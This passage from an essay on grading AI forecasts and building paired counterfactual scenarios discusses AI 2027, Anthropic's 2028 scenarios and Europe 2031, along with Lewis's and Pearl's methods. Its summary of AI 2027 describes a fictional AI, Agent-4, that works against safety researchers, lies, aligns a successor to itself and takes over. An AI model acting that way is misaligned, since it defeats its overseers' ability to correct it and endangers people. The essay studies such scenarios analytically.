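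The overall figure depends on how one averages the predictions. The graders sorted them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent depending on the method. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The graders prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute, which is a poor guide to what AI can do.

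One prediction received two very different grades. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a person would need to do them. Progress on this measure was 66 percent as fast as the originally published curve predicted. But that curve contained an error, and progress was 104 percent as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' model with the same dates. Anyone who plans to grade a scenario later should therefore save the numbers behind it as well as the graph.

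Dividing the scenario's elapsed time by the observed pace gives a revised date. The scenario starts in April 2025, and its decisive acceleration runs from January to December 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months later. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the acceleration would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the acceleration to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

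This calculation assumes that real events follow the scenario's path at a different speed, which is harder to defend for politics than for test scores. In the scenario, the Chinese government nationalizes AI research in mid-2026 and merges the best researchers into one collective. When Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again in August 2026, they counted this prediction as a miss. It makes little sense to say that China was moving toward nationalization at 75 percent speed, because its government may never nationalize AI research.

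The August grade put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75 percent as his working figure. At that speed the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The AI Futures Project thought its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The story was also about right that China's best models would trail by six months; the measured gap was about seven. Real companies had weaker security than OpenBrain had in the story, and the public took much less interest in AI than predicted, at least on the survey the project had chosen. The rise from 65 to 75 percent reflects changes to the list of predictions as well as faster progress. The project removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, and began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models.

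### Outside checks

Other people have graded the scenario too, with mixed results. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a blogger found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was only a month behind the scenario. But the predictions were less than five months old in August, so a month's delay means that events moved at about five-sixths of the predicted pace. Early predictions are also easy to get right, and the AI Futures Project's own graders acknowledged that some of what the scenario described for late 2025 was already true when it was published.

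The blog Second Thoughts made a more serious objection. The scenario's climax depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the authors call *uplift*, and in their own spreadsheet it had grown at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose they had predicted that uplift would go from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and later decided that it had gone from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the original start of 1.2, it rose by 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, or 17 percent. Measured from the corrected start, it rose by 0.25, or 83 percent. The reply explains the grade, but it also means that AI was helping researchers less in 2025 than the authors had believed, and nobody could observe uplift directly.

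One reader commented on the same blog that the scenario combines two stories. In the first, familiar trends continue until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly becomes able to do most white-collar work. The first story could prove accurate and the second could still be wrong. Lifland thinks that evidence distinguishing the explosive view from more gradual ones will appear before then, but that people will have to look for it carefully.

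AI's benchmark scores can also improve faster than its performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released figures of the same quality.

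A grade also needs a comparison with other forecasters. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but were also too slow, as was Todd himself. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though slightly. *AI 2027* was too fast by a quarter to a third, by its authors' own grading, while most other forecasters were too slow.

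### The model behind the dates

The scenario's dates drew on a statistical model of when AI would match the best human programmers. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's roughly 300 lines of code. Much of the critique concerned the "superexponential" option, in which the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. The curve reaches infinity in five years whatever task length it starts from, so much of the forecast comes from the choice of curve when it should come from the data.

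Lifland had released an improved model in June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger who had experimented with the code reported setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defends the authors in part, arguing that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. The authors replied that theirs was the "least bad" model available, and that publishing it let others see, criticize and build on their reasoning. This is a good reason to publish a model, though the least bad model may still be too weak to base decisions on.

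In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues conceded part of the point, listing "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from task lengths alone. One was that people disagree strongly about the superexponential curve and get vastly different dates as a result. They gave the most weight to a new method that extrapolates uplift, and also used the growth of AI companies' revenue. Lifland had never fully trusted the original model, which forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028. His own median was 2030, and in the story one arrives in March 2027.

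A good grade for the scenario doesn't show that the model behind it is sound, because a bad method can still produce a roughly correct date. Agreement among methods is also weak evidence. The three methods used in August gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat reassuring, although they acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views. Less than three months later, new evidence surprised all three authors.

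### The acceleration at Anthropic

That evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 after METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

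Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. Algorithms account for only about half of all progress, so this makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a 1.7-times overall speed-up by November below 4 percent.

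The forecasts moved earlier in response. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. After METR's assessment, all of the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of it arriving in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

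There are good reasons for caution about "five months ahead":

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and a METR researcher who wanted far more concrete evidence published.
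- METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also thought its estimate might be too low, if automating more of the research speeds things up further.
- The estimate concerns one company, while the revenue figure in the February grading came from another, OpenAI. OpenBrain is fictional, so graders can compare it with whichever real company leads on each measure. The resulting composite may look further along than any single company is.

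Grading from public information alone would also have missed much of the change. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The case for acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic had not yet released. Public evidence about a baseline set inside AI companies will probably arrive late and be incomplete.

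### The branch nobody observes

Suppose two authors write pairs about the treaty, and both predict a 30 percent risk of catastrophe without it. One thinks the treaty would cut the risk to 20 percent, the other to 2 percent. If the governments never sign, the two authors get the same grade whatever happens, because they made the same prediction about the only world anyone can observe. Their disagreement about whether the treaty would cut the risk by 10 or 28 percentage points remains untested. In the notation used earlier, events can test Y(*x₀*, *b*), the outcome without the treaty, but the value of the treaty is the difference between that and Y(*x₁*, *b*), the outcome with it, which never happens. Researchers can save a computer game and play it both ways from the same point, but they can't do that with a treaty.

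If the governments do sign, the other world can be checked against events, but the baseline no longer can. A pair can therefore predict the branch that occurs perfectly and still be badly wrong about the effect of signing. Even for that branch, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the risk was 30 percent or 20.

The AI Futures Project ran into a version of this problem with its own forecasts. Until August 2026 its forecasters had not been clear on whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down, and some had privately assumed the second. They now forecast a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts are more useful as a baseline for judging a policy because they leave the policy out. But if governments impose a serious slowdown, later events will not show whether the forecasts were right.

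Grading can still help with a pair of scenarios when it tests the assumptions they share. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether OpenBrain keeps using an AI that may be misaligned, and both assume that OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A company with a six-month lead can pause for a few months and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead cannot. Nobody has observed either ending, but the estimate suggests that slowing down would put the leader's position at greater risk than the scenario implies, so readers should adjust the contrast between the endings as well as the dates.

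### When the forecast reaches the people it describes

Publishing a scenario can also change the events later used to grade it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to start a broad conversation about how to steer toward good futures, and it reached people with the power to do so. According to Antena 3, Vice President JD Vance appeared to allude to it in May 2025 while talking about the AI arms race between the United States and China.

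This feedback could make the forecast either less accurate or more. If officials read *AI 2027*'s account of a race that ends in catastrophe and agree to slow down, it will look like a bad forecast because it worked as a warning. If they instead decide they must beat China, or if investors decide that AGI is near and fund bigger data centres, it will look like a better forecast than it was. Marcus accused it of the second effect, arguing that it was "practically marketing materials" for companies raising money and that many of its arguments had turned up in Washington. He showed that powerful people had paid attention to it, but to show that it changed any decision he would need to know what happened in another unobserved world, where nobody published it.

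An author can reduce this problem by marking which predictions publication could plausibly affect. A think tank's story has little influence on a test score three months later, but it may well affect what a president says about China. Public interest in AI should be among the easiest things to raise, yet it was the scenario's largest error in the August grading. The authors had predicted a rise, and the survey they chose showed none.

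## Choosing what to change and where the worlds part

After finishing the baseline, an author must choose what to change in the second world and when the change begins. An AI treaty could come about through a close vote in the US Senate in 2028, a different winner of the 2024 presidential election, or a century in which the great powers learned to trust one another. Changing the Senate vote leaves a world otherwise much like the baseline, but a century of trust would require rewriting the history of both world wars.

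### Six tests for a counterfactual

Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals in their 1996 volume. For the treaty, they come out like this:

| Criterion | What the author should do | In the treaty pair |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Name one cause and one outcome | Write "the Senate ratifies the treaty in 2028" instead of "the world takes AI seriously" |
| Cotenability | Link cause to outcome with assumptions that can all be true together, alongside the change itself | If fear of AI made both governments sign, they should still be afraid when they think about cheating |
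| Minimal rewriting | Alter as few established facts as possible | Change a senator's vote and leave the Cold War alone |
| Fit with theory | Use links that agree with well-supported theories | Governments go on looking for advantages over rivals after they sign |
| Fit with statistics | Use links that agree with known frequencies | Cheating should be about as common as it was under earlier arms treaties |
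| Projectability | Draw out implications that somebody can check elsewhere | If inspections deter cheating, earlier treaties with inspectors should show fewer violations |

Being clear about what to change is harder than it looks. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, ate oatmeal for breakfast and wonders what he would have eaten if there had been none in the kitchen. The answer depends on why there was none. If he had skipped the shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have had bread. He thinks people go wrong by asking what would have happened in the most *likely* circumstances without oatmeal, which usually means no shopping. The marches and frightened senators in the treaty world came from the same mistake. The solution is to imagine the oatmeal gone and leave the rest of the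 kitchen as it was.

Cotenability was the issue in a dispute about American railroads. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without them the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early ought to predict railroads as well, so Fogel's assumption about the engine undermined his premise that there were no railroads.

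Virmajoki thinks it is a mistake to demand that our theories predict the change a counterfactual starts from. After a car hits a wall at 100 km/h, we can usefully ask what would have happened at 40 without changing the laws of physics. By this reasoning, an author may impose a treaty on governments that would never have signed one. But whatever made them unwilling to sign would still apply afterward, and would probably lead them to cheat.

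The rule against rewriting excludes stories in which, say, Napoleon has missiles. Virmajoki accepts it only as a rule of thumb, because a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, even though there are no similar cases for judging what would have followed. He is also doubtful about projectability, since a prediction may fail because of some side assumption, and people who have to prepare for the future can't wait for the tests to finish. For a pair of scenarios, though, checking the links on other cases may be the only test available, because nobody will observe both worlds.

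### The most similar world

The six criteria give little guidance on timing. The most useful idea for that comes from the American philosopher David Lewis's work on what counterfactual sentences mean. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), he proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A and without C.

The philosopher Kit Fine objected with an example about nuclear war. Most people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where he presses it but a wire fails and nothing happens looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so Lewis's proposal seems to make the sentence false.

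Lewis answered in 1979 by setting out which similarities count. In order of importance, the closest world should

1. avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
2. match ours exactly for as much of history as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations of those laws.

Rough resemblance to our world after the worlds part counts for little or nothing in judging which world is closer. The holocaust world matches ours exactly until just before Nixon acts, and it needs only one tiny "miracle", such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain. The world with the faulty wire needs a second miracle, and it never matches ours exactly again, because Nixon remembers pressing the button and his fingerprints are on it. The holocaust world is therefore closer, since the second miracle produces only a rough resemblance.

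This is a reason for scenario writers to make the worlds part as late as possible. Suppose the treaty world begins with a different president in 2024. By 2028 that president has also changed trade policy, chip exports and relations with China, so comparing the worlds shows the effect of the whole presidency, not just the treaty. If the worlds part at the Senate vote, all of those things are the same in both worlds on the day of the vote. The treaty needs 67 of 100 senators, and it gets 67 in one world and 66 in the other. That one vote also explains why an equally worried country failed to sign, so the author doesn't have to find another reason.

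The best places for the two worlds to split are events that chance could easily have changed, such as a close vote, an illness or a storm. These events work roughly like a coin flip in an experiment, because whatever decided them has little to do with how dangerous AI is or how careful governments are.

A divergence can also come too late. If a senator who has opposed the treaty for years changes her mind during the roll call, readers will want to know why. Lewis allowed for a short transition before the change, and a story needs one too. The writer could instead make her undecided all along and have a hearing the week before go badly in one world.

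### The cost of a small hinge

A small, late change keeps the worlds alike, but the author then has to show why it matters so much. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. Sending the car the right way changes very little. But a historian who argues that this would have prevented the First World War has to show how one death could set off a general war, which the alliances and mobilization plans partly explain. The historian also has to show that no later crisis would have set it off instead, which is much harder.

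Experts may overrate turning points of this kind. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, examined moments that specialists often treat as turning points in relations between the United States and China. They interviewed 15 experts, read work by many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools of thought. They then estimated what probability each school would give to five possible futures, and how those probabilities would change under four different pasts. In one of these pasts, Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, and in another, the United States had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

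None of the 80 revised forecasts turned a likely event into an unlikely one. The analysts most worried about China put the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years at 39 percent, and lowered it to 32 percent for a world in which Taiwan was better defended. Removing the two wars, the largest change to history in the study, lowered the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan by only 3 points. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that many supposed turning points are "red herring hinges".

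This was a pilot project, and the probabilities are the researchers' estimates of what experts believe, so it can't show what would have happened. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a single decision changes everything. Experts' judgment of which turning points matter is a poor guide. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998), Tetlock found that specialists tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it threatened their preferred theory, and to accept it when it excused one of their failed forecasts.

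A small change can have large effects if something amplifies it. A vote turns a small difference in opinion into a yes or a no. Building a chip factory commits a country for a decade. In AI scenarios the usual amplifier is automated research, since a lead of a few months can grow if AI systems are building their successors. The amplifier deserves the closest scrutiny because most of the difference between the endings comes from it.

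### Two votes in *AI 2027*

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, now does most of the company's research and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. Safety researchers have found circumstantial evidence that it is working against them, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

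The vote does well on most of the tests for a hinge. The antecedent is clear, the worlds are identical up to the vote, and a 6–4 split could plausibly have gone the other way. The slowdown ending attributes the result to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both were already present in the shared part of the story, where a leaked memo causes an uproar and 20 percent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The scenario therefore doesn't explain why two members voted differently, though this hardly matters when the vote is so close.

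After the vote to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and in mid-2030 the AI that eventually takes over kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The company goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and by January 2028 it has one that really shares its developers' goals. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown, so the difference in outcome depends on what people do with about four extra months.

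Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions", so the pair might change how hard alignment is as well as the vote. The story gives some reason to think it changes only the vote. In the race ending, Agent-4 aligns its successor to itself within weeks, so the problem is solvable in that world too. The optimistic assumption is that people can do the same in a few months with weaker AI that they don't fully trust.

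Even if the difficulty is the same in both worlds, the vote matters only at certain levels of difficulty:

| What alignment takes | Vote to continue | Vote to slow down for a few months |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fixes | People keep control | People keep control |
| A few months of serious work | AI takes over | People keep control |
| Years of work | AI takes over | AI takes over |

*AI 2027* shows the middle row, where the committee's decision matters most. A slowdown of this length would save nobody if alignment takes years, and it would waste time if quick fixes work.

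The authors also wrote the two endings differently. For the race ending, they followed what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown, they asked what would most likely lead to people staying in control. They explain in a note that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The endings therefore compare a typical world with one selected for its good outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people keep control in 20 percent of worlds after a vote to continue and in 50 percent after a vote to slow down. Slowing down then raises the chance of keeping control by 30 percentage points, but readers see one catastrophe and one success. The authors think slowing down is the better choice, though they warn that neither ending is a recommendation. A third ending, in which the committee slows down and the authors again follow what seems most plausible,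 would have told readers more about the effect of the vote, and it might have ended badly.

Some events after the vote are consequences of it, though they look like extra changes. In the slowdown ending, the President forces five trailing American companies to hand most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. The White House had drawn up this plan in August 2027, in the part both endings share, in case America's lead came under threat. Slowing down threatens that lead, so the vote leads the President to carry out the plan.

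A *bundled change*, by contrast, is several changes presented as if they were one. The AI Futures Project came close to this in its variation on the scenario, which gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind and also alters what happens when OpenBrain tries to shut Agent-4 down. The project announced both changes, but a reader who compares the outcome with the original can't tell how much of the difference comes from the rivals.

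### Anthropic's two worlds for 2028

Anthropic published its pair of scenarios in May 2026 to argue for tighter American controls on AI chips. Readers have to work out for themselves what changes between the two. One change involves *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale, through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

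| | World with a large American lead | Neck-and-neck world |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips and overseas data centres | Well-funded enforcement obstructs both routes | Chinese companies go on using both |
| Chipmaking equipment | China can't get advanced tools or servicing | Enforcement is weak |
| American chip exports | Washington closes loopholes | Washington loosens controls |
| Distillation | Washington disrupts it | It continues |
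| Adoption at home | American adoption succeeds | Beijing's "AI+" campaign pays off |
| Adoption abroad | Most of the world uses American AI | Cheap Chinese systems spread quickly |

The lead, 12 to 24 months in one world and a few months in the other, is supposed to follow from these differences. Readers can't tell what stricter enforcement on overseas data centres would achieve, because five other things change along with it. Adoption is the most awkward of them. AI+ is an existing Chinese policy, so it should be a background condition in both worlds, but it appears only in the bad one.

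The pair also lacks a world in which policy stays as it was in May 2026. Anthropic introduces the neck-and-neck world as one where America "has chosen not to act", but in its description America also loosens export controls, which would probably have different results from doing nothing. Chinese models in that world are a few months behind, and Anthropic put the actual gap in May at "at least several months", so the bad world may not be far from the present in model quality. The introduction makes it sound worse, with Chinese companies "even overtaking America".

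The pair also has no point of divergence, so nobody can say in which month the worlds part. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. It competes with Chinese developers, complains of distillation, and wants Congress to declare the practice illegal. The worse the alternative looks, the more valuable Anthropic's preferred policy seems, so the choice of baseline deserves particular suspicion.

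Anthropic makes a serious case that compute matters more than any other ingredient in AI, because most past gains have come from using more of it and because finding better algorithms takes experiments that also need compute. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that Chinese companies stay close anyway because they smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, and because they copy American models. Renting is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories also say that a shortage of compute is their main constraint.

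If this is right, most of the rows in the table describe one thing, Chinese access to American technology, and an administration could close the indirect routes as a single package. A pair of scenarios can legitimately differ by a whole package if somebody can choose that package. Officials would learn from the pair what the package is worth, but not which parts to keep if Congress passes only half of it.

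Separating the effects of each policy takes more worlds, and the effects may overlap. Anthropic notes that a lower ceiling on compute would also hamper distillation, which needs a minimum amount of compute to work well. Suppose the American lead is 6 months under current policy, 10 if Washington only stops distillation, 14 if it only tightens the compute controls, and 16 if it does both. An author who adds the distillation measures first will credit them with 4 months and the controls with 6, while one who adds the controls first will credit them with 8 and the distillation measures with 2. Both attributions are correct, so an author should state the order used.

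Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the pair two weeks after it appeared, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded, including that there are only two scenarios. He thinks several others are more likely than either of Anthropic's, though he doesn't write them out. He also doubts that national AI systems can be kept apart as neatly as the pair implies, since the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

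His strongest objections are about how model quality turns into national power. Anthropic assumes that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's research found that earlier technologies spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to change armies. Anthropic also assumes that China would adopt AI faster than America, but Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, two years of near-equal models would do much less damage than they do in the neck-and-neck world. He adds that the pair leaves out harms from the controls, which may push China to build its own chip industry and make cooperation on safety harder. These harms grow if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power.

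Ding is weaker on timing. He mocks the idea that transformative AI is always two years away, and one of his readers complained that he barely considers the possibility of very fast progress. METR's later finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic supports that complaint, but it doesn't refute his point that armies and companies may be slow to use even very good models. Writers in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, dispute the broader premise that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best AI to rivals, calling it a fallacy.

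Anthropic's own evidence suggests a cleaner pair. In the baseline, American law still covers only the sale of chips. In the twin, Congress extends it to remote access in early 2027 by a narrow vote, and Chinese companies lose the data centres they rent in Southeast Asia. The other export rules, AI+ and distillation start out the same in both worlds. The difference in 2028 might be much smaller than 12 to 24 months, but readers would know what caused it.

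### *Europe 2031* and the missing twin

*Europe 2031* starts in January 2025 and came out in June 2026, so about its first year and a half is real history. After that, things go wrong year by year. In 2027 criminals use a powerful open-source model for a wave of ransomware attacks. In 2029 Washington rations access to the best AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier. By 2031 Washington is trying to seize ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the world's chipmakers depend on. *Europe 2031* covers the alternative in an epilogue set in 2034 and five recommendations: huge investment in compute, a coalition of middle powers, labour-market reform, a push into robotics, and a positive vision of what AI can do for society. The authors say they have not tried to supply that vision.

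Those recommendations would change five variables, some of them enormously. In the story, Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute and America has 80 percent. The authors call Europe's present response ten to a hundred times too small. A twin that adopted all of the recommendations would differ from the baseline almost everywhere within a year or two.

It would also face Elster's objection to Fogel. In the scenario, Europe declines because its institutions depend on consensus and careful procedure, which lead officials to put off hard truths. That explains the failure well, but it also implies that the same institutions would reject the five recommendations. An author can impose the reforms anyway, just as Virmajoki removes the oatmeal, and ask what would follow. This is reasonable for a work meant to "shake the continent into action", since the change might come from readers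 who act on it. But the author would still have to explain how the same governments carry out the reforms for years afterwards.

The story contains smaller turning points that avoid most of this trouble. Before the ransomware wave, Germany and France propose that critical public services use only European AI, and the organizations that have already switched are the ones that end up paying ransoms. A paired version could drop that proposal and keep the attacks. In 2029 the European Union tries to use its "trade bazooka", a legal power to retaliate against economic pressure, to win first-tier access to American AI, but the vote falls short of the required majority. Switching one or two governments' votes would take very little rewriting. The new version would then need to show how Washington responds to the threat, which the published story doesn't need because the vote fails.

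## Carrying the change through the second world

Suppose the European Union wins its 2029 vote in a twin of *Europe 2031*. Officials in Washington have to answer the threat, and AI companies have to plan around their answer. If the author changes too little, people behave as if the vote had never happened. But Europe still has the same few data centres the morning after the vote, and if an earthquake hits Taiwan that summer in the baseline, it should hit in the twin too. Changing too much would produce two unrelated stories.

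### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a procedure for deciding what would have happened if something had gone differently. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives three steps:

1. *Abduction*: use what happened to infer the background, meaning the hidden facts that produced it.
2. *Action*: make the change, "bending the course of history (minimally)".
3. *Prediction*: work out what follows from the inferred background and the change.

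In an invented example, a company sells hospitals an AI agent that no outsider has tested, and a month later the agent deletes patients' records. Would outside testing have prevented this? Suppose the agent has a dangerous flaw in 20 percent of possible worlds, and hospital staff set it up wrongly in 10 percent, whether or not it has the flaw. Either problem causes the deletion. Testers would find and fix three flaws out of four but couldn't prevent the staff's mistakes.

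| Hidden facts | Worlds | Records lost without testing | Records lost with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw only | 180 | 180 | 45 |
| Staff mistake only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 145 |

The hospital loses its records in the baseline, so abduction keeps only the 280 worlds where that happens without testing. The agent has the flaw in 200 of them, which raises the probability of a flaw from 20 to 71 percent. In the action step, we send the agent to the testers and leave the flaws and the staff's mistakes unchanged. In the prediction step, 145 of the 280 worlds still lose the records, so testing had a 48 percent chance of preventing this accident.

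A writer who skips abduction and imagines a fresh world with testing draws from all 1,000 worlds, and the records survive in 855 of them. That is the right set of worlds for calculating P(Y | do(testing)), the chance of an accident if somebody requires testing, before anyone knows how things turned out. But the resulting story will probably contain no accident, and readers will credit testing, even though the accident would have happened even with testing in more than half of the worlds that match the baseline.

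Fiction writers invent the hidden facts as well as the visible ones, so they can decide on the cause before writing either world. If the staff made a mistake, the agent deletes the records in both worlds. If the agent had a flaw that testers could find, the deletion happens only in the baseline. Either cause is legitimate as long as the writer keeps it the same in both worlds.

Pearl uses a fire to show how much the two calculations can differ. A fire needs both oxygen and a lit match. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a room has both or neither. Across all rooms, striking a match would start a fire half the time. But if we already know that a room has no fire, the coin must have left it without oxygen, so striking a match there would not start one.

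A *twin network* is a diagram that keeps the background the same in both worlds. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), a work on medical reasoning, explains how to build one by drawing the causal model twice and having the two copies share their hidden causes. The hospital diagram would have two testing decisions and two outcomes, but only one flaw and one staff mistake, each with arrows into both worlds.

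Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, apply this kind of reasoning to policies that take control of something other factors used to influence. In the baseline, the company skips testing because it is in a hurry. If a law requires testing in the twin, the hurry no longer determines whether the company tests, but it may still lead the company to cut corners elsewhere, as reluctant governments may cheat on a treaty.

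The twin network assumes that every hidden cause is the same in both worlds. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) describes a looser version in which some of them may differ. An author can use this version in a story that runs for decades, but has to tell readers which causes differ.

### The same luck in both worlds

Luck is part of the background too. Pearl describes a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a coin toss correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Either guess wins half the time, so on average the choice makes no difference. Yet a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost, because the coin would have landed the same way.

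Sharing luck also makes small effects easier to see. If A and B are the outcomes in the two worlds, the variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely an outcome varies. The covariance measures how much the two outcomes move together, and equals their correlation times both standard deviations. Suppose we score how well each world has gone by 2040 from 0 to 100. Suppose also that luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a treaty raises the score by 3 points.

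| | Worlds written independently | Worlds that correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 100 + 100 − 0 = 200 | 100 + 100 − 180 = 20 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 14.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Chance that one pair makes the treaty look harmful | 42% | 25% |
| Pairs needed for a standard error of 1.5 points | 89 | 9 |

The third row assumes that differences follow a bell curve. When an author invents each world's luck separately, a single pair is only slightly better than a coin toss at showing whether the treaty helps. If the two worlds share most of their luck, the author needs a tenth as many pairs, but a single pair still points the wrong way a quarter of the time.

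Epidemiologists have met this problem in simulations that follow thousands of imaginary people through an outbreak. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) report that a vaccine can seem to increase disease even when it can only help, because chance events differ between the runs with and without it. Starting both runs from the same random seed, so that the computer produces the same list of random numbers, only partly solves this. Once one run uses a number that the other doesn't, every later event may get a different number. Klein and colleagues matched the numbers decision by decision, which in some applications cut the number of simulations they needed by more than a factor of ten.

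An author who writes two stories with the same opening tends to invent a different scandal, election upset and technical breakthrough for each world after the first difference, and soon the worlds have little in common besides their first chapter. The author can avoid this by making a dated list of chance events before writing either story, and including each event in both unless the initial change would prevent or alter it.

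It isn't always obvious what counts as the same event in both worlds. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, imagine a patient who might catch an infection at a clinic appointment. One health worker sees the patient in the baseline, and another, equally infectious, does so in the twin. The random draw that decides whether the patient is infected could be tied to the appointment, in which case it stays the same, or to the particular pair of patient and worker, in which case the twin needs a new draw. Buffalo and colleagues consider both choices coherent, but say that no program can decide for the modeller. An AI scenario raises the same question if a researcher leaks a memo in the baseline and somebody else holds her job in the twin.

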